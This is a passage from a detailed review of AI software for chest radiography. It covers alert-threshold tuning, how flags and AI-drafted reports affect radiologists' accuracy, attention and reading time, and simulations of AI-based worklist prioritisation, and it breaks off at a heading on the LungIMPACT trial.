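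Hospitals with limited capacity may prefer to decide first what share of X-rays to flag, then set the threshold to match. In *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms*, Duncan, Dudman and colleagues (2026) judged that radiologists in Glasgow could handle flags on 15% of X-rays. They combined four of a commercial product's scores into one score for suspected cancer and tried two thresholds on 979 X-rays. A panel of radiologists had judged 77 of these suspicious enough for urgent investigation.

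The threshold with the best Youden's index flagged 233 X-rays, including 64 of the 77 suspicious ones. The threshold meant to flag 15% flagged 122, including 46 of the 77. The second threshold therefore flagged 111 fewer X-rays, but 18 of those 111 were suspicious. The panel had no clinical history or earlier images, so some of those 18 may have shown old scars or cancers that doctors already knew about.

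### Why a threshold that works in testing misfires in a clinic

Researchers in Moscow looked for the best threshold for the same product on two sets of X-rays. *AI-Based CXR First Reading* reports that Youden's index was highest at a threshold of 0.5 on 73 selected X-rays and at 0.17 on 4,752 X-rays from routine practice. Even at 0.17, the software did worse on the routine X-rays than it had on the selected ones, with sensitivity falling from 90% to 77% and specificity from 89% to 81%.

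Youden's index doesn't depend on prevalence, so the lower rate of disease in the routine set can't alone explain the shift. Differences between the images probably mattered more. The researchers had chosen the 73 test images to be clear and free of technical defects, whereas routine images include faint and ambiguous findings that may get middling scores. The test set was also so small that a few X-rays could have moved the best threshold.

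The mix of patients can have a similar effect. The Glasgow threshold meant to flag 15% of X-rays flagged 12.5% in a new group of outpatients and patients referred by family doctors. In another set from the same health board, where almost two-thirds of patients were in hospital, it flagged 25.8%. The X-ray machine can also have this effect. In breast screening, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that the same threshold flagged 5.0% of cases from one manufacturer's machines and 23.5% from another's.

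Software updates can change the alert rate even if the threshold stays the same. The three versions that Fehr and colleagues tested had almost the same AUC, between 0.78 and 0.80, but their scores were distributed differently on the scale from 0 to 100. A threshold of 40 gave a sensitivity of 79.8% in version 5, 88.9% in version 6 and 66.7% in version 7. A screening programme that kept this threshold would have sent 27% of people for a sputum test with version 5, 46% with version 6 and 10% with version 7.

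The same problem affected software from another company, Lunit. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for tuberculosis screening, describes an update that raised the software's median score from 0.35 to 0.61. With the old threshold, specificity would have fallen from 45.8% to 23.1%.

### Separate thresholds for inpatients and outpatients

In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) developed a way to fit thresholds to a hospital's own patients. They first measured the software's sensitivity at each threshold on 563 images from an emergency department, which were chosen to include plenty of disease and read by six radiologists. They then used 15,786 consecutive images from one year at a university hospital to estimate what share of inpatients and outpatients the software would flag at each threshold.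 Other hospitals could repeat this second step with little work, because nobody has to read the X-rays to count flags.

The researchers then lowered each threshold until one more percentage point of sensitivity would raise the alert rate by more than one percentage point. They considered these the lowest thresholds a hospital could justify, and a hospital might reasonably choose higher ones.

To check the new thresholds, another radiologist read 200 of the inpatient X-rays and 200 of the outpatient ones. Of those 200 outpatient X-rays, 23.5% showed a pleural effusion. The table applies the results to 1,000 outpatients, of whom 235 would have an effusion and 765 would not.

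| Threshold for effusion | Effusions flagged | Effusions missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (0.145) | 110 | 125 | 15 | 88% |
| Fitted to inpatients (0.033) | 150 | 85 | 90 | 62% |
| Fitted to outpatients (0.009) | 205 | 30 | 235 | 47% |

The default threshold misses more than half of the effusions but rarely raises a false alarm. The lowest threshold catches 95 more effusions and adds 220 false alarms. Most of the added false alarms come toward the low end of the range. Lowering the threshold from 0.145 to 0.033 adds just under two false alarms for each extra effusion caught, and lowering it from 0.033 to 0.009 adds 2.6.

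The benefit may be smaller than the table suggests. The radiologist who read the sample was told to mark anything a sensitive AI should flag, so the effusions the AI missed at the default threshold may include many faint ones. At that threshold, the AI flagged 76.3% of effusions in inpatients but 46.8% in outpatients, perhaps because inpatients tend to have larger effusions.

The stopping rule seems to take account of how common a disease is, but a little algebra shows that it doesn't. If *p* is the share of patients with the disease, then

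alert rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate

Suppose a lower threshold raises both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate by one point. The alert rate then rises by *p* + (1 − *p*), or one point, whatever the prevalence *p*. The rule therefore sets the threshold where sensitivity and the false-alarm rate rise at the same pace, which is also where Youden's index peaks. Both methods would choose the same threshold on a single set of X-rays, but they can differ here because the sensitivity comes from one set and the alert rate from another. The method usefully adapts to the scores that the software gives to local X-rays, but it does not give false alarms more weight when a disease is rare.

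This matters most for rare findings. At the point where the rule stops, raising sensitivity by one more percentage point adds 10 flags per 1,000 patients. For effusions in outpatients, about 2.4 of those flags are right and 7.6 are wrong, or roughly three false alarms for each extra effusion flagged. Only 2.5% of the outpatients had a pneumothorax, so 0.25 of the 10 flags would be right and 9.75 wrong, or 39 false alarms for each extra pneumothorax flagged.

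The threshold fitted to outpatients raised sensitivity for consolidation from 53.2% to 97.9%, but the software then flagged 70% of all outpatients. Radiologists would have little reason to pay attention to a mark that appears so often.

For nodules in inpatients, the method instead raised the threshold, from 0.089 to 0.186. The share of inpatients flagged fell from 38.7% to 22.0%. In the sample of 200, false alarms dropped from 60 to 34 and accuracy rose from 69.5% to 82.5%. The software flagged 10 of the 11 nodules at either threshold, so sensitivity stayed at 90.9%. The fall in false alarms is much more certain than the unchanged sensitivity, because 11 nodules are too few to rule out that the higher threshold would miss noticeably more of them in a larger group.

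### What radiologists do with the extra flags

Rudolph and colleagues tested only the software, while Tomiyama and colleagues tested how the threshold affects radiologists. Tomiyama and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had done so. Three residents and three fully qualified radiologists read 375 X-rays in two sessions a month apart. In each session, they read the images first without AI and then with the software in one of two settings. The sensitivity-first setting used a threshold of 0.10 for every finding. The specificity-first setting used 0.35 for lung opacities (nodules, masses and consolidations) and 0.25 for effusion and pneumothorax. The order of the settings was random, and the readers did not know which setting they were using.

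For lung opacities, readers had a specificity of 52.3% with the sensitivity-first setting and 57.3% with the specificity-first setting, a statistically significant difference. Their sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two settings.

However, most of that difference existed before the readers had seen any AI output.

| Lung opacities | Sensitivity-first session | Specificity-first session |
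|---|---|---|
| False alarms by the software alone, on 236 X-rays without an opacity | 144 | 107 |
| Readers' specificity without AI | 54.8% | 59.1% |
| Readers' specificity with AI | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Change in points | −2.5 | −1.8 |

The two assisted readings differed by 5 points, but 4.3 of those points were already there in the unassisted readings. The readers happened to be stricter in the session with the specificity-first output, even before they saw it. The threshold itself can account for only about 0.7 points. Sensitivity rose by the same amount in both sessions, with 27 more correct readings out of 834 in each.

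For pneumothorax, the software found all 29 cases in both settings, with 5 false alarms in one and 4 in the other, so readers saw almost the same flags. Yet their sensitivity rose significantly in the specificity-first session, from 90.8% to 97.7%, and barely changed in the other, from 93.1% to 94.3%. Sessions can evidently differ this much by chance, without a difference in threshold.

The readers also rejected most of the software's false alarms for lung opacities. In the sensitivity-first setting, the software raised 144 false alarms, while the average reader had raised about 107 without AI. Even if the software also flagged all of the reader's false alarms, at least 37 of its own were on X-rays that the reader had correctly called clear. With AI, the average reader's false alarms rose by only 6 in this setting and by about 4 in the specificity-first setting. Readers may have accepted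 a few more false flags than these increases show and withdrawn some false alarms of their own, but the software's 37 extra false alarms still added only about 2 to the average reader's total.

Some of this resistance may come from the study's design. The readers had already recorded an answer for each X-ray, and flags may influence people less at that point than while they are forming an answer. The settings also differed less than their names suggest, since even the specificity-first one flagged 45% of X-rays without an opacity. A stricter threshold might change radiologists' reports more.

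The extra flags did not slow the readers down. Assisted reading times did not differ significantly between the settings. They were 41% shorter than unassisted times in the sensitivity-first setting and 46% shorter in the specificity-first one. These reductions are weak evidence that AI speeds up reading, because the readers had just looked at the same images.

The fully qualified radiologists' sensitivity for lung opacities improved significantly only with the specificity-first setting. The researchers suggest that too many flags may lead experienced readers to rely less on the software. That is plausible, but the study included only three fully qualified radiologists, and the sessions differed by chance in other ways.

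A flag that a radiologist rejects can still take up time beyond the reading itself. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026) interviewed hospital staff in Glasgow before and after the software that Duncan and colleagues studied was introduced. After using it, most thought it flagged too much, and few found that acceptable. One radiologist described asking colleagues for a second opinion on young patients' X-rays that they would have reported as normal if the software had not marked the hila as abnormal. Another had found several cancers that the software had missed. A higher threshold would reduce the excess flags but make the software miss more cancers.

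### Changing the threshold in practice

The best account of people changing a threshold during routine work comes from tuberculosis screening in Manila. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the charity Médecins Sans Frontières set up the software there. It shows how a team can choose a threshold and keep revising it, but not how a threshold affects radiologists' reports, because staff used the software's score to decide who needed a sputum test.

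Before the software arrived, radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people, or 35%, for a test. The team ran the software on the same 641 X-rays and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27, so a threshold of 27 would have matched the radiologists' referral rate. They started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases. The laboratory could test about 30 people a day and the team screened up to 87, so laboratory capacity also limited referrals to about 35%. After two weeks the software was referring 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28.

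Eight months later, the team looked at people who scored just above the threshold. Of the 473 people with scores from 28 to 31 who gave a sample, only 7 had tuberculosis, so the team raised the threshold to 32. On the data collected up to then, the new threshold would have avoided 402 tests and missed 7 of 340 cases (2%). The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have avoided 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases (26%).

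These figures probably understate the number of missed cases, because people with low scores were tested only if they had symptoms or a radiologist was concerned. After the change to 32, the share of screened people found to have tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%, a larger drop than the loss of 2% of cases would explain. Chance or a different mix of people could account for the rest.

Changing the threshold also affected staff's confidence in the software. They lost confidence when it disagreed with a radiologist about a particular patient, and gained confidence when they saw the programme's results and knew they could adjust the threshold.

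Much less evidence comes from hospitals where radiologists read with AI support. The Singapore clinic described earlier lowered its threshold, but that alone does not show how the change affected the radiologists' reports. No published study appears to have compared radiologists' reports from before and after a hospital changed its threshold.

### What adjustable thresholds gain and lose

A hospital can use adjustable thresholds to match the number of flags to its patients and staff, but the gain is limited because moving a threshold always trades one kind of error for another. Duncan and colleagues gained more by changing how the software's scores were combined. The manufacturer had set a separate threshold for each of five findings, and the software flagged an X-ray if any score exceeded its threshold. This method flagged 33 of the 77 suspicious X-rays in Glasgow. Duncan and colleagues'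 combined score flagged 46 at the same specificity of 91.6%. One of its four components was the tuberculosis score, probably because X-rays labelled as tuberculosis in the software's training resembled those that the Glasgow radiologists found suspicious.

Setting separate thresholds for finer groups of patients may add little. Chen and colleagues cite a study in Uganda in which separate thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. A history of tuberculosis makes a much larger difference. In a South African study they describe, one product had a specificity of 87% in people who had never had tuberculosis and 37% in those who had, because old scars can look like active disease. A higher threshold for people with past tuberculosis would reduce false alarms but could miss those whose disease had returned. Chen and colleagues think it may be better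 to compare these patients' X-rays with their earlier ones.

Thresholds could also be fitted to individual radiologists, for example by showing fewer flags to someone who already calls too many X-rays abnormal. There is no direct evidence that this works. It would also require the kind of long individual test that Yu and colleagues call for.

One disadvantage of local thresholds is that the reliability of a flag varies from place to place. In the effusion example, a flag is right 88% of the time at the default threshold and 47% at the lowest one. Radiologists who move between wards or hospitals would have to adjust how much they trust a flag. About one in six of the hospital patients studied by Rudolph and colleagues had an effusion score between the inpatient and outpatient thresholds. Whether the software flagged their X-rays would depend only on whether they were inpatients or outpatients.

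Changing the threshold also makes results harder to compare. A published study that used the default threshold would no longer describe the software as the hospital uses it, and two hospitals' alert rates could differ because of their settings rather than their patients. If a hospital didn't record when it changed its threshold, nobody could later tell whether a rise in missed nodules came from the software, the setting or the radiologists.

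Whether a hospital can legally change the alert threshold depends on the product and the country. In *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, Awais and Rehman (2026) expect every hospital to test software on its own patients. They think hospitals may adjust thresholds if the product's specifications and local rules permit it, but that retraining the software will almost always need the manufacturer's involvement and a regulator's review. In the United States, manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve a plan for certain future changes in advance. Tomiyama and colleagues caution that freely adjustable thresholds could be a problem for regulators, because manufacturers have to show how a device performs under controlled conditions.

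As a compromise, manufacturers could test a few settings and let hospitals choose among them. Each setting would have known error rates, and hospitals could still use different settings for different wards. To choose well, a hospital could run the software in the background on its own recent X-rays and count the flags at each setting, then have radiologists read a sample to see how many flags are right and how much disease the software misses. It would need to repeat this after every software update. If the manufacturer withholds the scores below the threshold, as in Mardin, a hospital cannot find out what a lower setting would catch unless the manufacturer runs the test.

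## What does AI change in reading time, attention and report writing?

AI seems to save time more reliably on writing reports than on looking at the image. In two tests during patient care, radiologists who edited an AI draft finished each X-ray almost half a minute sooner. Reviewers rated their reports as good as those written without a draft, or slightly better. AI boxes and labels speed up some readings but slow down others because radiologists have to check them.

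### Where radiologists look

In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists with 11, 5 and 1 years of experience searched 180 chest X-rays for nodules and masses while an eye tracker recorded where on the screen they looked. They read every X-ray once with boxes around suspected lesions and once without. They thought an AI had drawn the boxes, but the researchers had arranged them to be right 80% of the time. Of the 120 X-rays with a lesion, 96 had a correct box, and of the 60 without a lesion, 12 had a false one.

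On the X-rays with a correct box, the researchers found a pattern they call "find fast, verify thoroughly". The readers' eyes reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and spent 1.3 seconds longer on it. But the readers also took 4.9 seconds longer per X-ray and looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lung area.

The order of the sessions could explain much of it. All three radiologists read with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later, so they may have been slower with boxes because the task was new. The X-rays with no lesion and no box help test this, because readers had no box to verify. On these X-rays, two of the readers moved their eyes 39% and 83% further in the session with boxes. On X-rays with a correct box, the increases were 48% and 75%. The study's appendix seems to have its two session columns swapped, and these figures correct for that. Most of the extra searching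 therefore probably had little to do with the boxes. Session order is a weaker explanation for how soon the readers reached the lesion, because they were slower overall in the session with boxes.

The other reader searched much less when there was no box. On X-rays with neither a lesion nor a box, this reader's median time fell from 16.8 seconds without AI to 4.1 seconds with it, and their eyes travelled less than half as far. The reader also raised far fewer false alarms on these X-rays. But on X-rays with no box, the reader found 8 of 12 lesions without AI and only 2 with it. The average for all three readers obscures these changes.

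Three readers are too few to show how common either pattern is. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast their results with a mammography study in which readers with AI looked longer at lesions but covered less of the breast. Whether AI makes radiologists search more or less of a chest X-ray is still unknown.

### Before or after the first judgement

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared concurrent reading with a second-reader arrangement among 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a probability for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start, and eight saw it after giving a first answer, which they could then change.

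| | AI output from the start | AI output after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that the radiologist reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Wanted a second opinion on a finding they saw but the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
| X-rays on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

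The two accuracy rows cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree, because the reference standard is more reliable for these.

Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. The benefit of accepting correct output and the harm of accepting wrong output nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy was 91% in one group and 90% in the other. For findings that needed urgent care, the timing of the output made almost no difference to how often radiologists accepted a flag (67% against 65%). The researchers suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into these findings.

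The AI's flag influenced radiologists in addition to the probability printed beside it. Radiologists who saw the AI output from the start reported 20% of findings rated just below the 60% threshold for a flag, and 48% of those rated just above it. Among radiologists who did not see the output from the start, the share rose from 25% to 40%. The probabilities just below and just above the threshold were almost the same, so the flag probably caused most of the jump.

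Veterinary radiologists who had already given an answer rarely changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. But in the second-reader study by Robert and colleagues, described earlier, readers revised enough answers to raise their sensitivity by more than 10 points. Those readers were looking only for nodules, whereas the veterinary radiologists would have had to go back through a form with 33 findings.

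The order also affected how confident the AI made radiologists feel. Asked on a seven-point scale whether the AI had increased their confidence, those who saw its output from the start averaged 4.3, compared with 3.0 in the other group. But both groups gave similar probabilities for the findings they reported. The AI may have changed how radiologists felt about their work more than how sure they were of particular diagnoses.

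Recording a first answer did not slow the work on average. Both groups took about 190 seconds per X-ray, although individual radiologists ranged from about one minute to more than six. With groups this small and varied, the study could easily have missed a real difference in time. Several of the other differences are also uncertain, and the study used a looser test of statistical significance than usual. The results support recording a first answer mainly as a protection against wrong flags, but it also leads radiologists to make less use of correct ones.

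One participant thought the AI could save more time if it put its findings into a report for the radiologist to edit. Several groups have since tested this idea on chest X-rays.

### Filling in a template

*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), the small study of structured reports mentioned earlier, separated the effect of AI from that of the template it filled in. Eight readers at University Hospital Aachen, two medical students and six residents, reported on the same 35 bedside X-rays from intensive care in three sessions. They typed a report in the first session, filled in a template in the second, and corrected a template that the AI had already completed in the third.

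The template listed findings such as an enlarged heart, effusions and opacities, with a menu for the severity of each. The study measured accuracy as agreement with six experts, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | Typed report | Empty template | Template completed by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Total time per X-ray | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
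| Time with eyes fixed on the X-ray | 18.2 seconds | 11.3 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| Time with eyes fixed on the report | 11.4 seconds | 4.8 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

The AI improved accuracy, but most of the time saving came from the template. Of the 63 seconds saved, 51 came from switching to the template and 12 from having the AI fill it in. For the four more experienced residents, the AI saved about 5 seconds, which was not statistically significant. The readers had to type their reports rather than dictate them, so the total saving looks larger than it would be in many hospitals.

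Readers looked at the X-ray for less than half as long with the AI-completed template as when typing. The novices' time on the image fell from 28.4 seconds to 8.8, while the experienced residents' time hardly changed. The X-ray's share of total viewing time rose from 61% to 68%, so Khoobi and colleagues' conclusion that structured reporting directs attention to the image is true of the share of time but not the amount.

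With both templates, readers concentrated on the areas the form covered. They paid less attention to the tops of the lungs, where cancers are easy to miss, and to structures outside the lungs and heart. The form also had no place to report a pneumothorax or a bone abnormality. The accuracy score included only the findings on the form, so it did not measure whether readers overlooked anything else.

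The readers all did the three sessions in the same order, with the same X-rays and at least two weeks between sessions, so practice could explain part of the improvement. It probably does not explain all of it, because accuracy barely changed between the first two sessions and then rose when the readers had AI.

### Editing a draft during patient care

The largest test in routine work took place at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals in the United States. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported from an AI draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they began using drafts. About 82% were chest X-rays. The software drafted each report within seconds, using the current image, an earlier one for comparison and the reason for the examination.

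Average documentation time fell by 29.4 seconds, from 189.2 to 159.8, with a margin of error of 21.5 seconds. Radiologists without access to the drafts did not speed up over the same period, so a general change at the hospitals probably does not explain the drop. However, the study was not randomised, and radiologists chose whether to use a draft. If they used drafts more often for easy X-rays, the software would look more helpful than it was.

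The researchers also put the total saving at just over 63 hours, which works out at about 19 seconds per X-ray. This is probably lower than the 29.4-second estimate because that estimate gives more weight to radiologists who read few X-rays. The 19-second figure is better for predicting a department's total saving.

Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or writing quality.

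The same software also searched its own draft reports for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention, ignoring any described as small or already known. The researchers ran it on 97,651 X-rays without showing the alerts to doctors. It flagged 78, about one a day, and the radiologist reported a pneumothorax in 56 of them. It also flagged 24 of the 33 cases that met the criteria and led a radiologist to call the clinical team.

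In one case, a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax and the patient went home from the emergency department. The hospital called the patient back six hours later. An alert might have prevented this, but only if someone had seen it. The sensitivity of 73% also leaves out any pneumothorax that the radiologists missed, because only cases in their reports counted.

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports a trial at three Chinese hospitals that assigned AI drafts at random. Ten junior radiologists worked with drafts from a model called Janus-Pro-CXR, and another ten worked without them. One radiologist from each group reported on each of 296 patients, and a senior radiologist then prepared the final report.

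Radiologists who were given AI drafts took 120.6 seconds per X-ray, compared with 147.6 for those who weren't. Five experts scored the quality of the AI-assisted reports at 4.36 out of 5 on average, and the other reports at 4.12. When the experts had to choose between two reports on the same patient, most of them preferred the one written with AI for 54.3% of patients. The figure for the AI's unedited drafts was only 30.4%, so the radiologists' editing mattered.

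These differences are less certain than the trial's small margins of error suggest. The statistical test treated the 296 patients as the sample, but each group had only ten radiologists. If chance had put two or three faster writers in the group with drafts, that group would have looked faster on every patient.

The newest results are for First Read, Aidoc's drafting product. Aidoc released them on 30 November 2026 and called them preliminary. Specialists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports without knowing which had involved First Read. For chest X-rays, they found a disagreement likely to matter clinically in 3.3% of reports with First Read and 4.8% without it, according to Imaging Technology News. For CT, the rates were 2.4% and 4.4%.

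This improvement in quality is larger than the one Huang and colleagues found, and a sample this large could reveal differences that a review of 800 reports would miss. But the comparison is fair only if the radiologists and the cases were similar with and without First Read. The FDA's breakthrough designation covers only four life-threatening findings, according to Imaging Technology News (2026), whereas First Read analyses chest X-rays broadly.

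### Errors that stay in the draft

When AI flags a finding, the radiologist looks at one area, decides whether the finding is real and describes it in their own words. Editing an AI draft also requires the radiologist to compare every sentence with the image and look for anything the draft leaves out. The sentence "the lungs are clear" means that the X-ray shows no lung disease of any kind. If it is wrong and the radiologist leaves it in, the signed report will miss the disease.

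A draft can also invent findings. For the radiologist, an invented finding is like a false positive, while an omission is like a false negative. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore had three chest radiologists rate reports from five models for hallucinations as well as diagnostic quality and clarity.

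The draft's wording can also change the diagnosis. In the Chinese trial, radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, and those without drafts in 36.1% of the same patients, a difference of about 48 people. Radiologists with drafts also turned uncertain statements such as "possible bilateral bronchitis" into definite ones. The researchers attribute this to greater confidence, which does not mean the diagnoses were right.

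The trial could not establish that, because its reference standard was the final report, which the senior radiologist prepared after reviewing the junior doctors' versions. If a draft led both the junior and the senior radiologist to diagnose pneumonia, the diagnosis would count as correct even if it was wrong. Losing the word "possible" can affect the patient, because a treating doctor might prescribe antibiotics for "pneumonia" but wait for more tests after reading "possible pneumonia".

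The evidence on omissions is reassuring but limited. Reviewers at Northwestern found no significant difference in omissions between reports with and without drafts, but they compared only 200 chest X-ray reports of each kind. With samples that small, a rise from 10 omissions to 16 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Radiologists later added a correction or other addendum to 17 of the 11,980 reports with drafts and 16 of those without, but these counts would not include errors that nobody noticed.

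For a typical chest X-ray at Northwestern, radiologists changed, added or removed about 31 words for every 100 in the AI draft. Much of that editing could be stylistic. A radiologist might rewrite three sentences without changing their meaning, then reverse a diagnosis by deleting the word "no", so the number of edited words doesn't show how much the meaning changed.

In Aachen, the readers' bigger problem was that they changed correct entries. The AI alone scored 0.81 for agreement with the experts, while readers who corrected its templates scored 0.71. The researchers had described the AI as a work in progress, and six of the eight readers said they had little trust in it. The AI had learned from X-rays and reports at the same hospital, so part of its advantage may have come from matching local habits in grading severity.

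A direct test would leave known findings out of drafts and count how many are still missing from the final reports. Huang and colleagues did not do this, nor did Khoobi and colleagues or the Chinese trial. Until someone does, the experiments with false all-clears described earlier are the best guide to the risk, although their readers were not also given a complete draft report.

### Why the time savings differ

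The studies measured different tasks and compared AI with different ways of working.

| Study | AI compared with | What the clock covered | Change per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto and colleagues | No boxes | Reading only | 4.9 seconds slower |
| Khoobi and colleagues | Typed report | Reading and reporting | 63 seconds faster |
| Khoobi and colleagues | Empty template | Reading and reporting | 12 seconds faster |
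| Huang and colleagues | The same radiologists' earlier reports | Documentation in routine work | 29 seconds faster |
| DeepSeek trial | Other junior radiologists | From opening the X-ray to the junior's finished report | 27 seconds faster |

The time saved also depends on the mix of normal and abnormal X-rays. Normal reports are short, and many radiologists already start from stored text, so a draft replaces less typing or dictation. In the Chinese trial, drafts saved 27.0 seconds on average, and 32.5 seconds for patients with at least three findings. As a share of total time, the saving was slightly smaller for these patients (16.4%, compared with 18.3% on average), perhaps because their drafts also took longer to check.

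Flags have the opposite effect, because an abnormal result gives the radiologist more to do. In *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026), the radiologist Curtis Langlotz says that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to sort true detections from false ones. Some of the veterinary radiologists also complained about spending time looking for things that they decided weren't there.

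The earlier example of 1,000 X-rays shows how false flags can use up the time that AI saves. Suppose an X-ray without a flag takes 5 seconds less to read than it would without AI, and an X-ray with a flag takes 15 seconds more. At the original threshold, the software flags 135 X-rays. The radiologist saves 4,325 seconds on the other 865 and loses 2,025 on the flagged ones, for a net saving of about 38 minutes. At the lower threshold, the software flags 235 X-rays, and the net saving drops to 5 minutes. These differences in reading time are invented, but they illustrate why the same product could save time in one hospital and almost none in another.

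The 5 seconds saved on each X-ray without a flag may also carry a risk. They could come from faster typing, which is harmless, or from a shorter search, which makes the radiologist more likely to miss whatever the software missed, as one of the readers in the eye-tracking study did. Reading time alone doesn't show which. In Munich, three of five radiologists read faster with AI, but EMJ reports no matching gain in accuracy.

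Measured times can also leave out work that AI creates or saves elsewhere. In Boston, according to Morton, the timing included filling in a template designed to resemble a real report, so the four seconds saved there did not come from reading alone. In the Chinese trial, timing stopped when the junior radiologist finished. The researchers suggest that clearer drafts might also speed up the senior radiologist's review, but they did not time it. If the senior radiologist instead had to check 48 additional diagnoses of pneumonia, some of the saved time would be lost.

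The same trial's estimate that a radiologist could save 90 minutes a day assumes that the radiologist reads 200 chest X-rays a day, saves 27 seconds on each, and keeps up that pace all day. Huang and colleagues caution that savings on individual X-rays may not raise productivity over the long term, and they call for longer studies.

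## Does moving flagged X-rays up the worklist help patients?

Worklist prioritisation gets X-rays reported sooner, but there is no good evidence yet that it gets patients with lung cancer diagnosed sooner. In a trial at five English hospital trusts, it cut the median wait for a report by 13 hours but barely changed the time to a CT scan or a cancer diagnosis. It looks more promising for emergencies, where doctors can act on a report at once, although most of the emergency studies measured only how fast the report or diagnosis came.

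### How sorting changes the wait

Suppose a radiologist has 100 unread X-rays, ten of them critical, and each takes three minutes to read. Reading them all takes five hours in any order, so moving the critical ones up the list only changes how long each patient waits.

| Order of reading | Critical and flagged | Critical but missed | All ten critical | The other 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | – | – | 152 minutes | 152 minutes |
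| 20 flagged, nine of them critical | 32 minutes | 182 minutes | 47 minutes | 163 minutes |
| 60 flagged, ten of them critical | 92 minutes | – | 92 minutes | 158 minutes |

When radiologists read X-rays in order of arrival, a critical one is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue, so it is finished after about 152 minutes on average. If the software moves 20 flagged X-rays to the front and nine are critical, those nine are finished after 32 minutes on average. The critical X-ray it missed is among the 80 unflagged ones and is finished after about 182 minutes on average, half an hour later than without the software.

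A lower alert threshold can catch that patient, but the other nine then wait longer. If the software flags 60 X-rays, including all ten critical ones, the missed patient's X-ray is read an hour and a half sooner and each of the other nine is read an hour later. Sorting becomes pointless as the alert rate approaches 100%, because flagging every X-ray leaves the queue in its original order. The Singapore clinic described earlier was well on the way to that point, since its software sorted 70% of X-rays as abnormal.

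The gain also depends on how long the queue is. If only five X-rays are waiting, moving the last one to the front saves 12 minutes.

### A simulated hospital

In practice, new X-rays keep arriving while the radiologist reads. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated such a queue with data from a university hospital in Hamburg. They used 1,408 examinations to set the pace of new X-rays and finished reports, and another 600 to set the frequency of eight findings. The simulation covered 11,000 days, or about a million X-rays. The software ranked each X-ray by its most urgent finding, with pneumothorax at the top.

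| Order of reading | Pneumothorax, average wait | Pneumothorax, longest wait | Normal X-ray, average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 minutes | 890 minutes | 80 minutes |
| AI with few false alarms | 36 minutes | 1,178 minutes | 114 minutes |
| AI with few missed findings | 37 minutes | 1,293 minutes | 102 minutes |
| AI with few false alarms and a cap on waiting | 39 minutes | 979 minutes | 114 minutes |
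| Perfect AI | 30 minutes | 320 minutes | 132 minutes |

Moving flagged X-rays up the worklist more than halved the average time that X-rays showing a pneumothorax waited to be read, close to what perfect software could achieve. But the longest wait rose by almost five hours, because the software missed 18% of pneumothoraces and some of those went to the back of the queue. At a more sensitive setting, the software missed only 5%, but the longest wait rose further, probably because the missed X-rays had more flagged ones ahead of them.

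Baltruschat and colleagues therefore added a cap. Once an X-ray had waited a set time, it moved to the front, whatever the software had found. The cap added only three minutes to the average wait for a pneumothorax and cut the longest wait by more than three hours. But the longest wait for a pneumothorax was still an hour and a half longer than when X-rays were read in order of arrival, and for a pleural effusion it was seven hours longer (1,357 minutes against 932). A shorter time limit would do more to help patients whose findings the software missed, but if it is too short, every X-ray soon counts as urgent.

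The simulated radiologist cleared the whole list once every 24 hours, which limited how long a case the AI missed could wait. In a department that never catches up, newly flagged X-rays would keep moving ahead of the missed one, which might wait indefinitely unless waiting times were capped.

Sorting can also save the most time where backlogs are long. In a simulation by Annarumma and colleagues, it cut the average delay for critical X-rays from 11.2 days to 2.7, while the delay for normal ones rose from 7.5 days to 13, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays*. Critical X-rays were therefore reported more than a week sooner, compared with 45 minutes sooner in the Hamburg simulation. Both simulations end when the X-ray is reported, so neither can show whether patients would be treated sooner.

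### The LungIMPACT trial

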